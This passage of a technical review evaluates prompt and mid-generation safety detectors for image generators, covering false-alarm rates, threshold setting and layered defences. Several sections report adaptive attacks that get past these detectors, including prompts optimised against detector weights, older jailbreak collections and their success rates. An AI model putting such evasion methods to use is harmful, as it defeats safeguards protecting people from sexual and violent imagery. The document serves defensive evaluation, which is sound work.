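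The recogniser may have learned to flag strange text rather than harmful text. Qi and colleagues' test wouldn't reveal this, because its harmless prompts are all ordinary captions. Adding harmless nonsense, such as random word fragments or badly garbled names, could check for it. Many operators would accept a recogniser that refuses nonsense, but not if it also refuses people who mix languages in one prompt.

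### Old attacks on new generators

Text optimised for one encoder may have little effect on another. *InGuard* reports how often prompts from two older collections, both optimised against early versions of Stable Diffusion, produced pornographic images on five current generators.

| Generator | MMA | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 11.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 2.7% | 44.8% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 25.5% | 60.3% |
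| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | 1.2% | 52.8% |
| InternVL-U | 4.7% | 44.8% |

Most of the MMA prompts no longer work, as expected if they depended on quirks of the old encoder. The Ring-A-Bell prompts still work about half the time, possibly because they contain enough readable explicit language for any encoder to recognise. If so, a check on the wording would also catch many of them.

Li and colleagues counted every unsafe input that a detector let through as a miss, whether or not it would have produced a harmful picture. But on a newer generator like FLUX.2 Klein, nearly all the missed MMA prompts would be harmless. A proper test of a current generator needs text optimised for its own encoder, which would presumably be more dangerous than anything in the old collections.

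### Attackers who know the detector

None of these attacks targeted the detector under test, though the attack on the MMA set used HyPE's encoder. Maljkovic and colleagues also tested HyPE on 1,000 random ViSU prompts against an attacker with full access to the detector, including its boundary. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much the attacker prioritises evasion over preserving the harmful meaning.

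| Weight given to evasion | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share caught by HyPE | 99% | 97% | 80% | 35% | 18% | 12% |

Maljkovic and colleagues reply that the prompts that get through have lost most of their harm, so HyPE is right to allow them. This is plausible, because evading HyPE conflicts with keeping a prompt's meaning. But they support the claim only with example prompts and sample images, and don't report how many images were still harmful. They could have counted these with NudeNet, which they ran on generated images in another experiment in the paper. The weights around 0.5 matter most, because there HyPE already misses two thirds of the prompts while the attacker is still trying to keep the meaning.

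The attack also ran for only 10 rounds, whereas Liu and colleagues used 500 to make CoPro's optimised prompts. A longer search might well preserve more of the harm at the same level of evasion.

Qi and colleagues attacked SafeGuider's recogniser with full knowledge of it, starting from the P4D prompts. They calculated the success rate by multiplying the share of prompts that got past the recogniser by the share of those that still produced nudity according to NudeNet. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack succeeded 87.22% of the time without any defence. With the recogniser in place, an attack not adapted to it succeeded 0.46% of the time.

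Inserting extra end-of-text markers into the prompts changed nothing. Optimising the text against the recogniser raised the success rate to at most 1.84%, when the attacker weighted evasion and harm equally. When the attacker optimised only for evasion, 7.34% of the prompts got through, but only 13.33% of those still produced nudity, so the success rate was 0.98%. This is evidence for the trade-off that Maljkovic and colleagues describe, though for a different detector. If the same 13% applied to the 88% of prompts that HyPE missed at the highest setting, about 12% of the attacks on HyPE would succeed.

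SafeGuider's result is therefore much better supported than HyPE's, but the 1.84% figure is still uncertain. The published percentages fit a set of 218 prompts, in which case the best attack succeeded on four of them. The test covers only nudity, one generator and one main method of attack, and NudeNet may have missed some nude images. The rate is also per prompt, so an attacker who made 40 independent attempts at that rate would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one harmful picture.

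Qi and colleagues also found that replacing the end-of-text vector directly gets past the recogniser, but that no typed prompt can produce the resulting table. Anyone who can edit the table is running the generator themselves and could turn the detector off.

There is no comparable test of Latent Guard in which the attacker has full access. The closest is the paraphrasing attack that Maljkovic and colleagues tailored to each detector's decisions. Latent Guard almost never caught it, even though the attack didn't use the detector's weights. Liu and colleagues, who released those weights, warn that malicious users could use them to craft prompts aimed at Latent Guard.

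Training a private copy keeps its weights secret, but text that gets past the released copy may still get past the private one, because the training method is public and the encoder may be too. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. An operator could measure it by optimising prompts to get past one copy and testing them on another, and could then add the ones the second copy misses to the next round of training.

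## Choosing the threshold and counting false alarms

Published tests of Latent Guard disagree partly because they use different thresholds. An operator also has to choose a threshold, and one that misses fewer prompts with blacklisted concepts will raise more false alarms.

### One threshold for several kinds of prompt

Latent Guard has an AUC of 0.985 on CoPro's explicit prompts, but its accuracy on them is only 0.868. Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on the threshold, and Liu and colleagues used one threshold for all of CoPro's test sets. Explicit prompts score high, so a fairly high threshold separates them best from safe prompts. Reworded prompts score lower, and that threshold would miss many of them.

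The bell-curve model from the synonym tests gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. In that model, the average explicit prompt is 3.07 standard deviations above the average safe prompt, and the average synonym prompt is 1.93 above the average safe prompt. The table gives the threshold in the same units.

| Threshold | Safe prompts blocked | Explicit prompts caught | Synonym prompts caught | Accuracy, explicit | Accuracy, synonym |
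|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 26% | 99% | 90% | 0.867 | 0.821 |
| 1.00 | 16% | 98% | 82% | 0.911 | 0.833 |
| 1.53 | 6% | 94% | 66% | 0.938 | 0.796 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 77% | 34% | 0.880 | 0.667 |

The accuracies in the top row are within one percentage point of the published ones. The best threshold for explicit prompts alone, 1.53, gives an accuracy of 0.938, so an AUC of 0.985 does not mean that the detector can classify 98.5% of prompts correctly.

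Sharing one threshold explains only part of the remaining gap. Under the same model, the best compromise for all six CoPro test sets is a threshold of about 1.07, which would give an accuracy of about 0.917 on explicit prompts, five points above the published figure. Either the real scores don't follow bell curves, or the threshold chosen on the validation prompts was too low for the test prompts.

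CoPro's test sets are half unsafe, so tuning the threshold for accuracy gives the miss rate and the false positive rate equal weight. If only 1% of real prompts are unsafe, there are 99 harmless prompts for every unsafe one. The threshold that is best on the balanced set is then best in practice only if one missed prompt is as bad as 99 wrongful refusals. An operator may well accept that tradeoff for sexual images of children, but is unlikely to accept it for "alcoholic", which is also one of CoPro's concepts.

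### When unsafe prompts are rare

Precision depends on three numbers:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of unsafe prompts in the traffic, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. In the tests by Maljkovic and colleagues, Latent Guard caught 35% of unsafe prompts from I2P and blocked 16% of harmless captions from COCO. Suppose a service with these rates receives 100,000 prompts, of which 1% are unsafe. Latent Guard catches 350 of the 1,000 unsafe prompts and blocks 15,840 of the 99,000 harmless ones, a precision of about 2%.

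| Unsafe share of traffic | Unsafe prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35 | 15,984 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 350 | 15,840 | 2.2% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 14,400 | 20% |

The two datasets are rough approximations of real traffic. The I2P subset has only 340 prompts, and the COCO set consists of 30,000 descriptions of photographs, which differ from what people write for an image generator. In the neutral test by Kim and colleagues, whose harmless prompts were written for image generators, Latent Guard caught 37.3% of the risky prompts and blocked 3.8% of the harmless ones. At these rates, precision at 1% unsafe traffic would be 9%. That is four times the figure from the two datasets, but it still means ten wrongful refusals for each correct one.

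For prompts like these, the operator needs a better detector rather than a different threshold. At a false positive rate of 16%, even a detector that caught every unsafe prompt would have a precision of only 6%. Raising the threshold doesn't help much. Under the bell-curve model, a recall of 35% and a false positive rate of 16% mean that the average unsafe prompt scores only 0.61 standard deviations above the average harmless one. A threshold that blocked just 0.5% of harmless prompts would catch 2.5% of the unsafe ones, for a precision of 5%.

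HyPE caught 66% of the I2P prompts and blocked about 1% of the captions, which gives a precision of about 40%. But the published accuracy on captions has only two decimals, so the true false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, and precision anywhere from 57% down to 31%. Results rounded to whole percentages are too coarse for traffic in which unsafe prompts are this rare.

Users notice false alarms more often than the per-prompt rate suggests. If a detector blocks 16% of harmless prompts at random, someone who submits ten of them has an 83% chance of at least one refusal. In practice, refusals depend on the prompt, and a person's prompts tend to resemble each other, so many users will see no false alarms, while someone who illustrates crime novels may see them constantly.

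### What a longer list costs

Every entry on Latent Guard's list adds a chance of a false alarm. If each of N concepts wrongly flags a harmless prompt with probability p, independently of the others, the false positive rate is

f = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With an overall false positive rate f of 16% and N = 578 blacklist entries, the false positive rate per entry, p, is about 0.03%. An operator checking any one entry would therefore see almost no false alarms from it. Doubling the list would raise the overall rate to about 29%.

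| Concepts on the list | False positive rate if concepts act independently |
|---|---|
| 58 | 1.7% |
| 289 | 8.3% |
| 578 | 16% |
| 1,156 | 29% |
| 3,000 | 60% |

At 3,000 concepts, the longest list that Liu and colleagues timed, the detector would refuse more than half of all harmless prompts.

The calculation assumes that the test used the 578 training concepts, because Maljkovic and colleagues state neither the list nor the threshold. This is reasonable because Liu and colleagues used those concepts for their own tests on outside datasets. If the list had all 723 CoPro concepts, p would fall to 0.024%, but doubling the list would still give a false-alarm rate of 29%.

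The bigger assumption is that false alarms on different concepts are independent. A caption about a butcher that comes too close to "stabbing" will probably come too close to "murder" as well, and one false alarm is enough to block it. A second set of similar concepts would therefore mostly flag captions that the list already blocks, so the false positive rate for a doubled list probably lies between 16% and 29%. Deleting half the entries would probably leave a rate above 8.3%, because the remaining entries flag many of the same captions.

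A few broad concepts probably cause a large share of the false alarms. The detector's log records which concept came closest, so an operator can use it to identify them. Liu and colleagues used the same threshold for every concept, but the method doesn't require this. An operator could set a stricter threshold for only the concepts that cause the most false alarms.

### Why surgery and boxing cause trouble

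False alarms cluster around certain subjects. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) looked for the reason in the geometry of the encoder's embeddings. They had a language model write 30 unsafe terms for each of CoPro's seven categories of harm, then used the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to turn each term into a single vector of 768 numbers.

They then measured how many directions the terms of a category spread over. Suppose the j-th direction accounts for a share pⱼ of the total variation. The effective rank is

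exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ).

If two directions each account for half of the variation, the effective rank is 2. If one accounts for 90% and the other for 10%, it is about 1.4, because the second direction adds little variation. Each unsafe category had an effective rank of about 22, and the seven categories together had an effective rank of about 187.

The figures of 22 and 187 directions are close to the highest possible, because subtracting the average vector leaves 30 terms spanning at most 29 directions and all 210 terms at most 209. A longer list of terms would have produced larger figures, so these don't measure the true extent of harmful language. But they show that unsafe terms don't line up along a few directions that a detector could check.

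The comparison between categories is stronger evidence. Park and colleagues measured how much the main directions of one category overlap with those of another, where 1 is complete overlap. The average overlap was 0.028 between unsafe categories, 0.021 between unrelated harmless categories, and 0.076 between groups of dog breeds. So unsafe categories such as "fraud" and "gore" have little more in common in the encoder than unrelated harmless ones do. When the team fitted shared directions to six of the unsafe categories, those directions covered the seventh much less well.

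This favours a detector that checks many separate concepts over one that measures a single "unsafe" direction, and it fits the finding that Latent Guard misses most concepts that have no neighbour on its list. But the study measured the encoder's own vectors for single terms. Its results don't apply directly to Latent Guard, whose mapping layer rearranges those vectors, or to a classifier with several layers, which can draw a curved boundary.

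The team trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones such as "umbrella" and "waterfall". They then tested how this simple boundary classified harmless terms close to unsafe ones, drawn from combat sports, military history, action films, emergency medicine, and hunting and butchery.

| Terms | Share the classifier flagged |
|---|---|
| Unsafe, held out of training | 94.5% |
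| Safety-adjacent | 27.0% |
| Ordinary | 3.4% |

The 27% figure probably understates the problem for subjects close to the boundary, because the safety-adjacent list contains many easy terms, such as "museum" and "market". Seven of its 150 terms, including "doctor" and "cooking", are also on the ordinary list. Two others, "bleeding" and "skinning", are also on the unsafe list. The encoder always gives a word on its own the same vector, so any classifier will get one of the two labels wrong for each of these words. The rest of the prompt is needed to tell whether "bleeding" refers to a first-aid class or a torture scene.

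With these rates, the overall false positive rate depends heavily on who uses the service. If 5% of harmless prompts are safety-adjacent, the classifier blocks about 4.6% of all harmless prompts. On a service for medical illustrators where half of harmless prompts are safety-adjacent, the same classifier at the same threshold blocks about 15%. A false positive rate measured on photo captions is therefore a poor guide for such a service.

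### Comparing a prompt with matched pairs

Park and colleagues built a method called CALM that compares each prompt with pairs of anchors instead of with unsafe terms alone. Each pair consists of an unsafe term and a harmless one with a related meaning, such as "physical attack" and "contact sport", "riot" and "protest", or "autopsy" and "medical study". A language model wrote 30 pairs for each of the seven categories. For a prompt with vector x, an unsafe anchor u and its harmless partner b, the margin is

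m = cos(x, u) − cos(x, b).

A positive margin means the prompt is closer to the unsafe anchor. In the earlier two-dimensional example, let "physical attack" have the same vector as "murder", (3, 4), and let "contact sport" have the vector (4.8, 1.4).

| Prompt | Similarity to "physical attack" | Similarity to "contact sport" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| homicide (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.94 | +0.02 |
| boxing (5, 0) | 0.60 | 0.96 | −0.36 |
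| picnic (4, −3) | 0.00 | 0.60 | −0.60 |

CALM uses the harmless term as a reference point, much as PurifyGen does by comparing with two lists, and boxing falls clearly on the safe side. Unlike PurifyGen, CALM matches the terms one to one and compares the whole prompt.

CALM then combines the 30 margins of a category into one score:

s = γ ln( (1/30) Σ e^(mᵢ/γ) ), with γ = 0.1.

The score lies between the average margin and the largest one. If 29 of the pairs have a margin of −0.05, the remaining pair needs a margin above 0.25 to make the score positive, so one chance resemblance usually isn't enough. For the same reason, an unsafe prompt that resembles only one anchor may be missed.

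CALM picks up to three categories with positive scores and shifts the prompt's embeddings, and later the image model's predictions, towards the harmless anchors. It doesn't refuse prompts, and if no category has a positive score, it changes nothing. The table compares CALM with SAFREE, an earlier method that removes one fixed set of unsafe directions from the embeddings. It shows how often prompts from three collections built to get past safety measures still produced nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

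| Collection | No protection | SAFREE | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 79.7% | 27.8% | 7.6% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 80.2% | 28.4% | 17.6% |
| MMA | 96.2% | 60.3% | 18.2% |

CALM also lowered the average rate of harmful images across I2P's seven categories from 37.8% to 15.9%. It added about two seconds to the 5.5 seconds an image took without it. In a test on only 30 prompts, a quarter of the anchor pairs worked about as well as the full set, so an operator might need only seven or eight pairs per category.

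The gains for harmless prompts are less certain. On ordinary COCO captions, CALM's pictures matched their captions about as well (0.309) as those from SAFREE (0.308) and the unprotected model (0.312). For safety-adjacent prompts, Park and colleagues show sample pictures and a test on embeddings. In that test, harmless terms kept more of their meaning when an edit followed the difference between paired anchors than when it deleted unsafe directions. They kept even more when the edit used only the categories that matched the prompt.

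The CALM paper doesn't report how many harmless prompts get a positive score. This matters little for CALM, where a false alarm only slightly alters the picture. But an operator who wanted to use the same score to refuse prompts would have to measure that rate first, because each false alarm would block a harmless prompt.

### Harmless prompts written close to the line

Ordinary captions are a poor test of false alarms because few come close to a forbidden subject. CoPro's safe prompts aren't much better, because the rewriting removed whatever made them risky. RevGen has three kinds of harmless prompts that are close to a forbidden character, and the same scheme works for other concepts. The examples for "murder" in the table are invented.

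| Kind of harmless prompt | Forbidden: Doraemon | Forbidden: murder |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, but allowed | Luffy, from another cartoon | a boxer knocks out his opponent |
| Associated with the concept | Nobita, Doraemon's friend | a detective dusts a table for fingerprints |
| Similar in appearance | a round blue robot animal without ears | an actor lies on a stage in fake blood |

The scheme has no row for innocent uses of the listed word, such as "a murder of crows over a cornfield". An operator should add some prompts of this kind.

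The classifiers in *InGuard* flagged 3.8% to 6.6% of RevGen's harmless prompts, but 35% to 47% of the requests for which the unprotected generator drew a safe picture. Both ranges are correct, because the first group was chosen by the content of the prompt and the second by the content of the picture.

For FLUX.2 Klein, most of the difference comes from prompts with a risky label for which the generator happened to draw something acceptable. Without protection, it produced safe images for 5,672 of the 10,000 prompts, and the classifier flagged about 2,650 of those prompts. RevGen has roughly 3,000 harmless prompts, assuming that few prompts fall into more than one risk category, so a false alarm rate of 4.9% on them accounts for only about 150. The other 2,500 or so had risky labels. Real traffic has a far smaller share of risky prompts than RevGen, so the 35% to 47% would shrink considerably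 in practice.

An operator therefore has to decide whether refusing a risky prompt counts as a false alarm if the picture would have been fine. If it does, the right threshold depends on the generator as well as the detector. *InGuard* sets separate limits for each generator. It refuses gore prompts outright at level 2 and above on Qwen-Image-2512 and InternVL-U, at level 4 and above on HunyuanImage-2.1 and FLUX.2 Klein, and only at level 5 on Z-Image-Turbo.

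### Setting a threshold on real traffic

Because the false positive rate depends so much on the traffic, an operator should set the threshold on its own prompts. It can do so without labelling many of them:

1. Decide what counts as a false alarm, and how many wrongful refusals are worth one caught prompt. The answer can differ between concepts.
2. Run the detector on about 10,000 recent prompts without blocking anything, and store each prompt's score and closest concept. Taking one prompt per user keeps heavy users from dominating the sample. With 10,000 prompts, the operator can measure a rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points.
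3. Choose a provisional threshold from the share of prompts above it. If nearly all traffic is harmless, a threshold that 1% of the prompts exceed has a false positive rate of about 1% at most, and nobody has had to label anything yet.
4. Read the 100 or so prompts above the threshold. This gives the precision directly. Sorting them by closest concept shows which entries need a stricter threshold or a narrower wording.
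5. Test a few hundred harmless prompts written close to the listed concepts, and set a separate limit for them. They may be too rare in the sample to affect the overall rate, but the people who write them will meet most of the refusals.
6. Measure recall at this threshold on reworded unsafe prompts, because explicit ones give too flattering a figure. If recall is too low, lowering the threshold will use up the allowance for false alarms, so better training data or another detector is the likelier remedy.
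7. Read some of the prompts that passed. In the example with 100,000 prompts, 650 of the 83,810 that got through were unsafe, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about eight. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold finds more of them, as long as the operator corrects for the uneven sampling when estimating the total.
8. Confirm the result on fresh prompts, and repeat the procedure when the list, the text encoder or the user base changes.

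The stored prompts also help when the operator wants to add a concept quickly. Scoring 10,000 prompts against one new entry should take seconds. If the entry flags 50 harmless prompts, it raises the false positive rate by up to half a percentage point, about 17 times as much as the average entry in the calculation above. The operator should then try a narrower phrase.

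## Combining the detector with checks during and after generation

A prompt detector gives the same prompt the same score every time, because the text encoder always produces the same embeddings for it. The picture changes from run to run because each run starts from different random noise, so one score has to cover every picture the prompt could produce.

A user might enter the prompt "a woman asleep on a white rug beside a spilled glass of red wine". Nothing in it is forbidden, so a good detector lets it through. Most of the pictures will show a woman sleeping, but in a few, the wine may spread under her head and look like blood. The harm arises only when the image model combines the harmless parts, and the embeddings don't determine how it will combine them.

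In the RevGen tests in *InGuard*, 0.4% to 3.2% of the prompts labelled free of gore still led to a gory picture, depending on the generator. Under the benchmark's rules, any visible blood counts as gore. For sexual content, the share was 0.1% to 0.5%. Some of these prompts may have wrong labels.

Harmless prompts make up nearly all real traffic, so even a low rate of harmful images from them matters. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 prompts are unsafe and a detector catches 900 of them. The 100 it misses produce at most 100 harmful images. If 0.5% of the 99,000 harmless prompts also produce harmful images, they add about 500 more.

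### Four layers in order of cost

Liu and colleagues recommend combining Latent Guard with three other measures. Their order suits an operator who can't afford to run a language model on every prompt:

1. A word filter, which costs almost nothing and catches the explicit prompts.
2. Latent Guard, which looks for rewordings among the prompts that remain.
3. Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that steers the image model away from unsafe content while it draws.
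4. A filter on the finished image.

Safe Latent Diffusion builds on classifier-free guidance, which many generators use to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each denoising step, the image model predicts the noise in the unfinished picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε₀ + η(εₚ − ε₀),

where ε₀ is the prediction without the prompt, εₚ is the prediction with it, and η is typically 7.5. If the two predictions for one value are 0.20 and 0.30, the model uses 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a term that pushes the result away from a set of unsafe concepts.

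This layer works better against non-sexual harms than against nudity. When Qi and colleagues ran its strongest setting on Stable Diffusion 1.4, only 3% of I2P's non-sexual prompts still led to harmful images, but 49% of its sexual prompts and 81% to 91% of the optimised nudity prompts still led to nudity.

The filter on the finished image also misses some blacklisted content. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker mainly looks for sexual content. In the same study, it passed 40% of I2P's sexual prompts and 94% of the non-sexual Ring-A-Bell prompts, though some of the resulting images were probably harmless. An operator whose list covers gore or copyrighted characters needs an image classifier trained on them.

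Combining checks helps more when they miss different requests. If two checks each miss 20% of unsafe requests independently, only 4% get past both. Two detectors that read the same embeddings will tend to miss the same prompts, so adding a check on the generated image should help more than adding another check on the prompt. False alarms add up in either case, and three checks that each block 2% of harmless requests can together block up to 6%.

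### Stopping a picture while it forms

Several newer detectors examine the image model's calculations partway through generation and stop it if they find a problem, which avoids the waste of finishing an image that would then be blocked.

| Detector | What it reads | When it decides | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGD, Yang and colleagues | The predicted noise | Step 5 of 50 | 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 photo captions | 92.5% average accuracy |
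| *InGuard* | An estimate of the finished image | After 44% to 50% of the steps | Up to 50,000 labelled examples per generator | 0.3 to 1.7 points below a classifier on the finished image |
| CSTI, Li and colleagues | The guidance signal | Step 15 of 50 | 144 examples of a concept and 256 harmless ones | 92% to 96% caught at 5% false alarms |

IGD is the simplest of them. The noise that the image model predicts depends on the prompt, so it contains information about the picture that is forming. Yang and colleagues feed this prediction into a small five-layer network. They did not train it on optimised prompts, yet it was at least as accurate on those as on ordinary unsafe prompts.

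IGD's false alarm rate is less impressive, since it would have to block 26% of the harmless captions to catch 95% of the ordinary unsafe prompts. Waiting longer doesn't reliably improve accuracy, which fell from 91.0% at step 5 to 80.8% at step 15 and was back at 90.3% by step 50. Combining the noise from ten steps raised accuracy to 97.0%, but the last of those steps is the end of the generation process, so this saves no computation.

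IGD reached 89.7% on 500 toxic posts from the web forum 4chan, which Yang and colleagues chose because their sentence structure resembled that of photo captions. This suggests that IGD doesn't rely on differences in style between I2P prompts and photo captions. IGD does worse on newer generators. With false alarms fixed at 5%, Li and colleagues found that it caught 91% of unsafe prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 76% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

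The mid-generation detector in *InGuard* works on something closer to a picture. Current generators draw in a compressed format, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Many of them learn to move from noise to picture along a straight line. If x₀ is the noise, x₁ the finished latent and t the fraction of the way covered, the point reached is

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀.

The direction of travel is v = x₁ − x₀, which the model predicts at every step. Rearranging gives an estimate of the finished latent from any point on the way:

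x₁ = xₜ + (1 − t)·v.

Suppose one value starts at −1 and should end at 3. At t = 0.4 it is 0.6, and the true direction is 4, so the estimate is 0.6 + (1 − 0.4) × 4 = 3. If the model predicts a direction of 3.5 instead, the estimate is 2.7. Such errors make early estimates rough, but the generator has already computed v, so making an estimate takes almost no extra computation.

An image classifier with 89 million parameters then checks the estimate for sexual content, gore and the five forbidden characters. The Alibaba team first trained it to imitate an ordinary image classifier on compressed photographs, which are easy to produce, and then trained it on labelled latents from the generator itself. On Z-Image-Turbo, training with the imitation stage and 5,000 labelled examples worked about as well as training without it on 20,000.

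Stopping at the chosen step saves 50% to 56% of the denoising steps, but only for blocked requests. Harmless requests still go through every step, and the check adds to their computation.

CSTI compares the two passes of classifier-free guidance, which the generator has to run anyway. The difference between them shows what the prompt contributes to the picture. Li and colleagues take this difference in a middle layer of the image model at steps 5, 10 and 15, reduce it to a few statistics and add those up with trained weights.

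The detector's threshold is set using 200 other harmless examples. It blocks a request if at most 14 of the 200 score at least as high as the request, which keeps the false alarm rate below 7.5% on average as long as real harmless traffic resembles the examples. In tests, the false alarm rate was 4.2%. It rose to between 10% and 16% when only one of the three steps was used.

Stopping at step 15 cut the time for a blocked image by between 61% and 72%. On Z-Image, the slowest generator tested, the time fell from 62 seconds to 23.

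Harmless prompts that closely resemble forbidden ones remain harder to classify. On 1,600 such prompts, CSTI wrongly blocked 5.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with 16.4% and 14.2% for Latent Guard. Li and colleagues had adapted CSTI with 200 prompts from the same benchmark, so an operator who skips that step would probably see more wrongful blocks.

CSTI also needs a generator that runs one pass with the prompt and one without it, and many fast models skip the pass without it. It needs a separate detector for each concept, so its false alarms add up as the list of concepts grows, as Latent Guard's do.

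The three detectors also differ in what they learned to predict. IGD's labels come from the prompts, and CSTI's examples represent a concept, whatever the resulting picture looks like. Only the detector in *InGuard* learned from labels for the generated pictures, so it is best suited to cases like the spilled wine.

### Refusing a prompt or repairing it

When a detector flags a prompt, the operator can refuse it or change it so that the generator produces an acceptable image. Changing the prompt makes false alarms less disruptive, since a user with a harmless prompt gets a slightly different image instead of none. But it also lets more harmful content through than refusing does.

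Qi and colleagues' SafeGuider repairs a prompt by deleting tokens. It first measures how much the safety score improves when each token is left out. It then searches combinations of deletions, keeping the six best candidates at each stage, for a version with a safety score of at least 0.8 whose end-of-text vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original. In an invented prompt about a detective who finds a mutilated corpse in a sunlit kitchen, the search would probably drop "mutilated" and "corpse" and keep the detective and the kitchen. It has fewer useful deletions to choose from when no single word conveys the violence, as in "a man whose life a rival has just ended".

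The repair removed 82% to 93% of the nudity that NudeNet had found on the six collections of sexual prompts, and 93% to 96% of the harmful content on the other themes. Refusal is safer than repair, because on I2P's sexual prompts the recogniser alone let 5.5% through, while about 17% of the nudity remained after repair.

SafeGuider rarely flags ordinary captions, and the user still gets a picture when it does. In the test, the full system took 76.9 seconds per prompt, compared with 65.0 seconds for generation alone.

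HyPS, the companion to HyPE, replaces the words that contributed most to HyPE's decision with antonyms from a thesaurus, so "naked" becomes "clothed". If the thesaurus has no suitable antonym, a language model with 14 billion parameters picks a safe word. Maljkovic and colleagues also tried deleting the words instead.

After deletion, HyPE accepted 85% of the prompts it had flagged. After replacement it accepted 65%, so an operator would still have to refuse about a third of the prompts or try again. The replaced versions had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.82 or 0.87, depending on the encoder. That is weak evidence that they kept what the user wanted, because prompts about a murder and a kiss can also have similar embeddings.

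HyPE was used to evaluate the repairs made by its own companion. A more independent test used 3,702 unsafe captions to search a collection of images. The top result was never safe before the repair and was safe 49% of the time afterwards. An image search always returns something, so part of the remaining 51% may reflect how many unsafe images the collection contains.

HyPS changes the wording of every prompt that HyPE flags. This rarely affects ordinary photo captions but often affects harmless prompts close to a forbidden subject.

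*InGuard* leaves the words alone and softens their embeddings. The method starts from 34 terms for forbidden content, in English and Chinese. For each token in a flagged prompt, it replaces the token, encodes the prompt again and measures how much of the result lies outside the directions of those terms. A ratio r compares this remainder with the average for the other tokens, so r above 1 suggests that the token carried some of the forbidden meaning. The strength of the repair is

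γ = σ((r − 1 − α) / τ),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, α shifts the cut-off and τ sets how gradual the change is. The new embedding is (1 − γ) times the original plus γ times a version without the forbidden directions.

A yes-or-no rule with α = 0.01 would leave a token with r = 1.009 untouched and fully replace one with r = 1.011. With τ = 0.01, the formula gives them strengths of 0.48 and 0.52, so a tiny difference in score no longer changes the picture much. The method has to encode the prompt once more for every word token, which adds a lot of computation when the prompt is long and the encoder has billions of parameters. The published savings in denoising steps don't account for this extra encoding.

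### A complete system on five generators

The full system in *InGuard* refuses only the most explicit sexual prompts and, depending on the generator, some or all of the gore prompts. It repairs the other risky prompts, including every request for the five characters that it doesn't refuse for another reason, and checks every picture midway through generation. The Alibaba team compared it with a conventional setup that uses a separate text classifier before generation and an image classifier after it. A harmless request counts as disturbed if the system blocks it or noticeably changes the picture.

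| Generator | Safe without protection | Safe with *InGuard* | Unsafe pictures made safe by repair alone | Harmless requests disturbed, *InGuard* | Harmless requests disturbed, separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0% | 98.2% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 9.9% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7% | 98.8% | 55.9% | 4.5% | 10.6% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3% | 97.9% | 29.9% | 3.5% | 9.3% |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | 56.7% | 98.6% | 67.6% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
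| InternVL-U | 48.2% | 98.2% | 54.1% | 3.1% | 9.5% |

The system removed 96% to 98% of the unsafe pictures that the unprotected generators produced. The safety rate counts a blocked request as safe, but the low disturbance figures show that the system doesn't achieve its safety rate by refusing every request.

The safety rates make repair look more effective than it was. On HunyuanImage-2.1, seven in ten of the unsafe pictures it was meant to fix were still unsafe afterwards, leaving the midway check to catch them. Repair without a later check would be a poor safeguard on any of the five models.

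The conventional arrangement was nearly as safe, at 97.0% to 98.8%, so *InGuard*'s main advantage is that harmless users notice it less often. But the conventional system refused sexual prompts from level 3 upwards, while *InGuard* refused them only at level 5 and repaired those at levels 3 and 4. Some of *InGuard*'s advantage therefore comes from a more lenient policy, which an operator could partly copy without working with the embeddings. Testing both systems with the same limits would show how much the policy contributes.

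RevGen also contains few deliberate attacks. According to *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, an article on the Swiss news site Watson, the security company White Circle found that automated attacks could still get OpenAI's and Google's commercial generators to produce forbidden images.

### Moving to a new generator

An operator has to retrain Latent Guard for each new text encoder. Detectors that work during generation also need retraining for each new image model, because each model has its own latents, noise and layers.

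For Latent Guard, the move costs some accuracy. The table compares the original with the version that Liu and colleagues retrained for OpenCLIP ViT-H.

| Test set | Accuracy with CLIP | Accuracy with OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, training concepts | 0.868 | 0.843 |
| Synonym, training concepts | 0.828 | 0.801 |
| Explicit, held-out concepts | 0.867 | 0.840 |
| Synonym, held-out concepts | 0.824 | 0.779 |
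| Optimised, held-out concepts | 0.819 | 0.784 |

In the last row, accuracy fell although AUC rose. The new detector ranked those prompts better, but the single threshold used for all the test sets worked less well for them. An operator who changes encoders therefore has to choose the threshold again, even if the detector seems to have improved.

Detectors that work during generation need more computing time to train, because their training examples come from running the generator. At the speeds in *InGuard*, generating 50,000 examples on one graphics card would take about 3 days with Z-Image-Turbo and 16 days with HunyuanImage-2.1. CSTI needs only 600 examples for its first concept, including those used to set the threshold, and generation can stop at step 15 for each. Based on Li and colleagues' timings, generating them would take about 8 minutes with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4 hours with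 Z-Image.

The word filter and the image filter work on the prompt text and the finished picture, so they need no retraining for a new generator. An operator can launch with those two, plus a language model that checks prompts if the budget allows, and add the internal detectors later. The image filter's decisions up to that point, with some human correction, can serve as labels for training those detectors.
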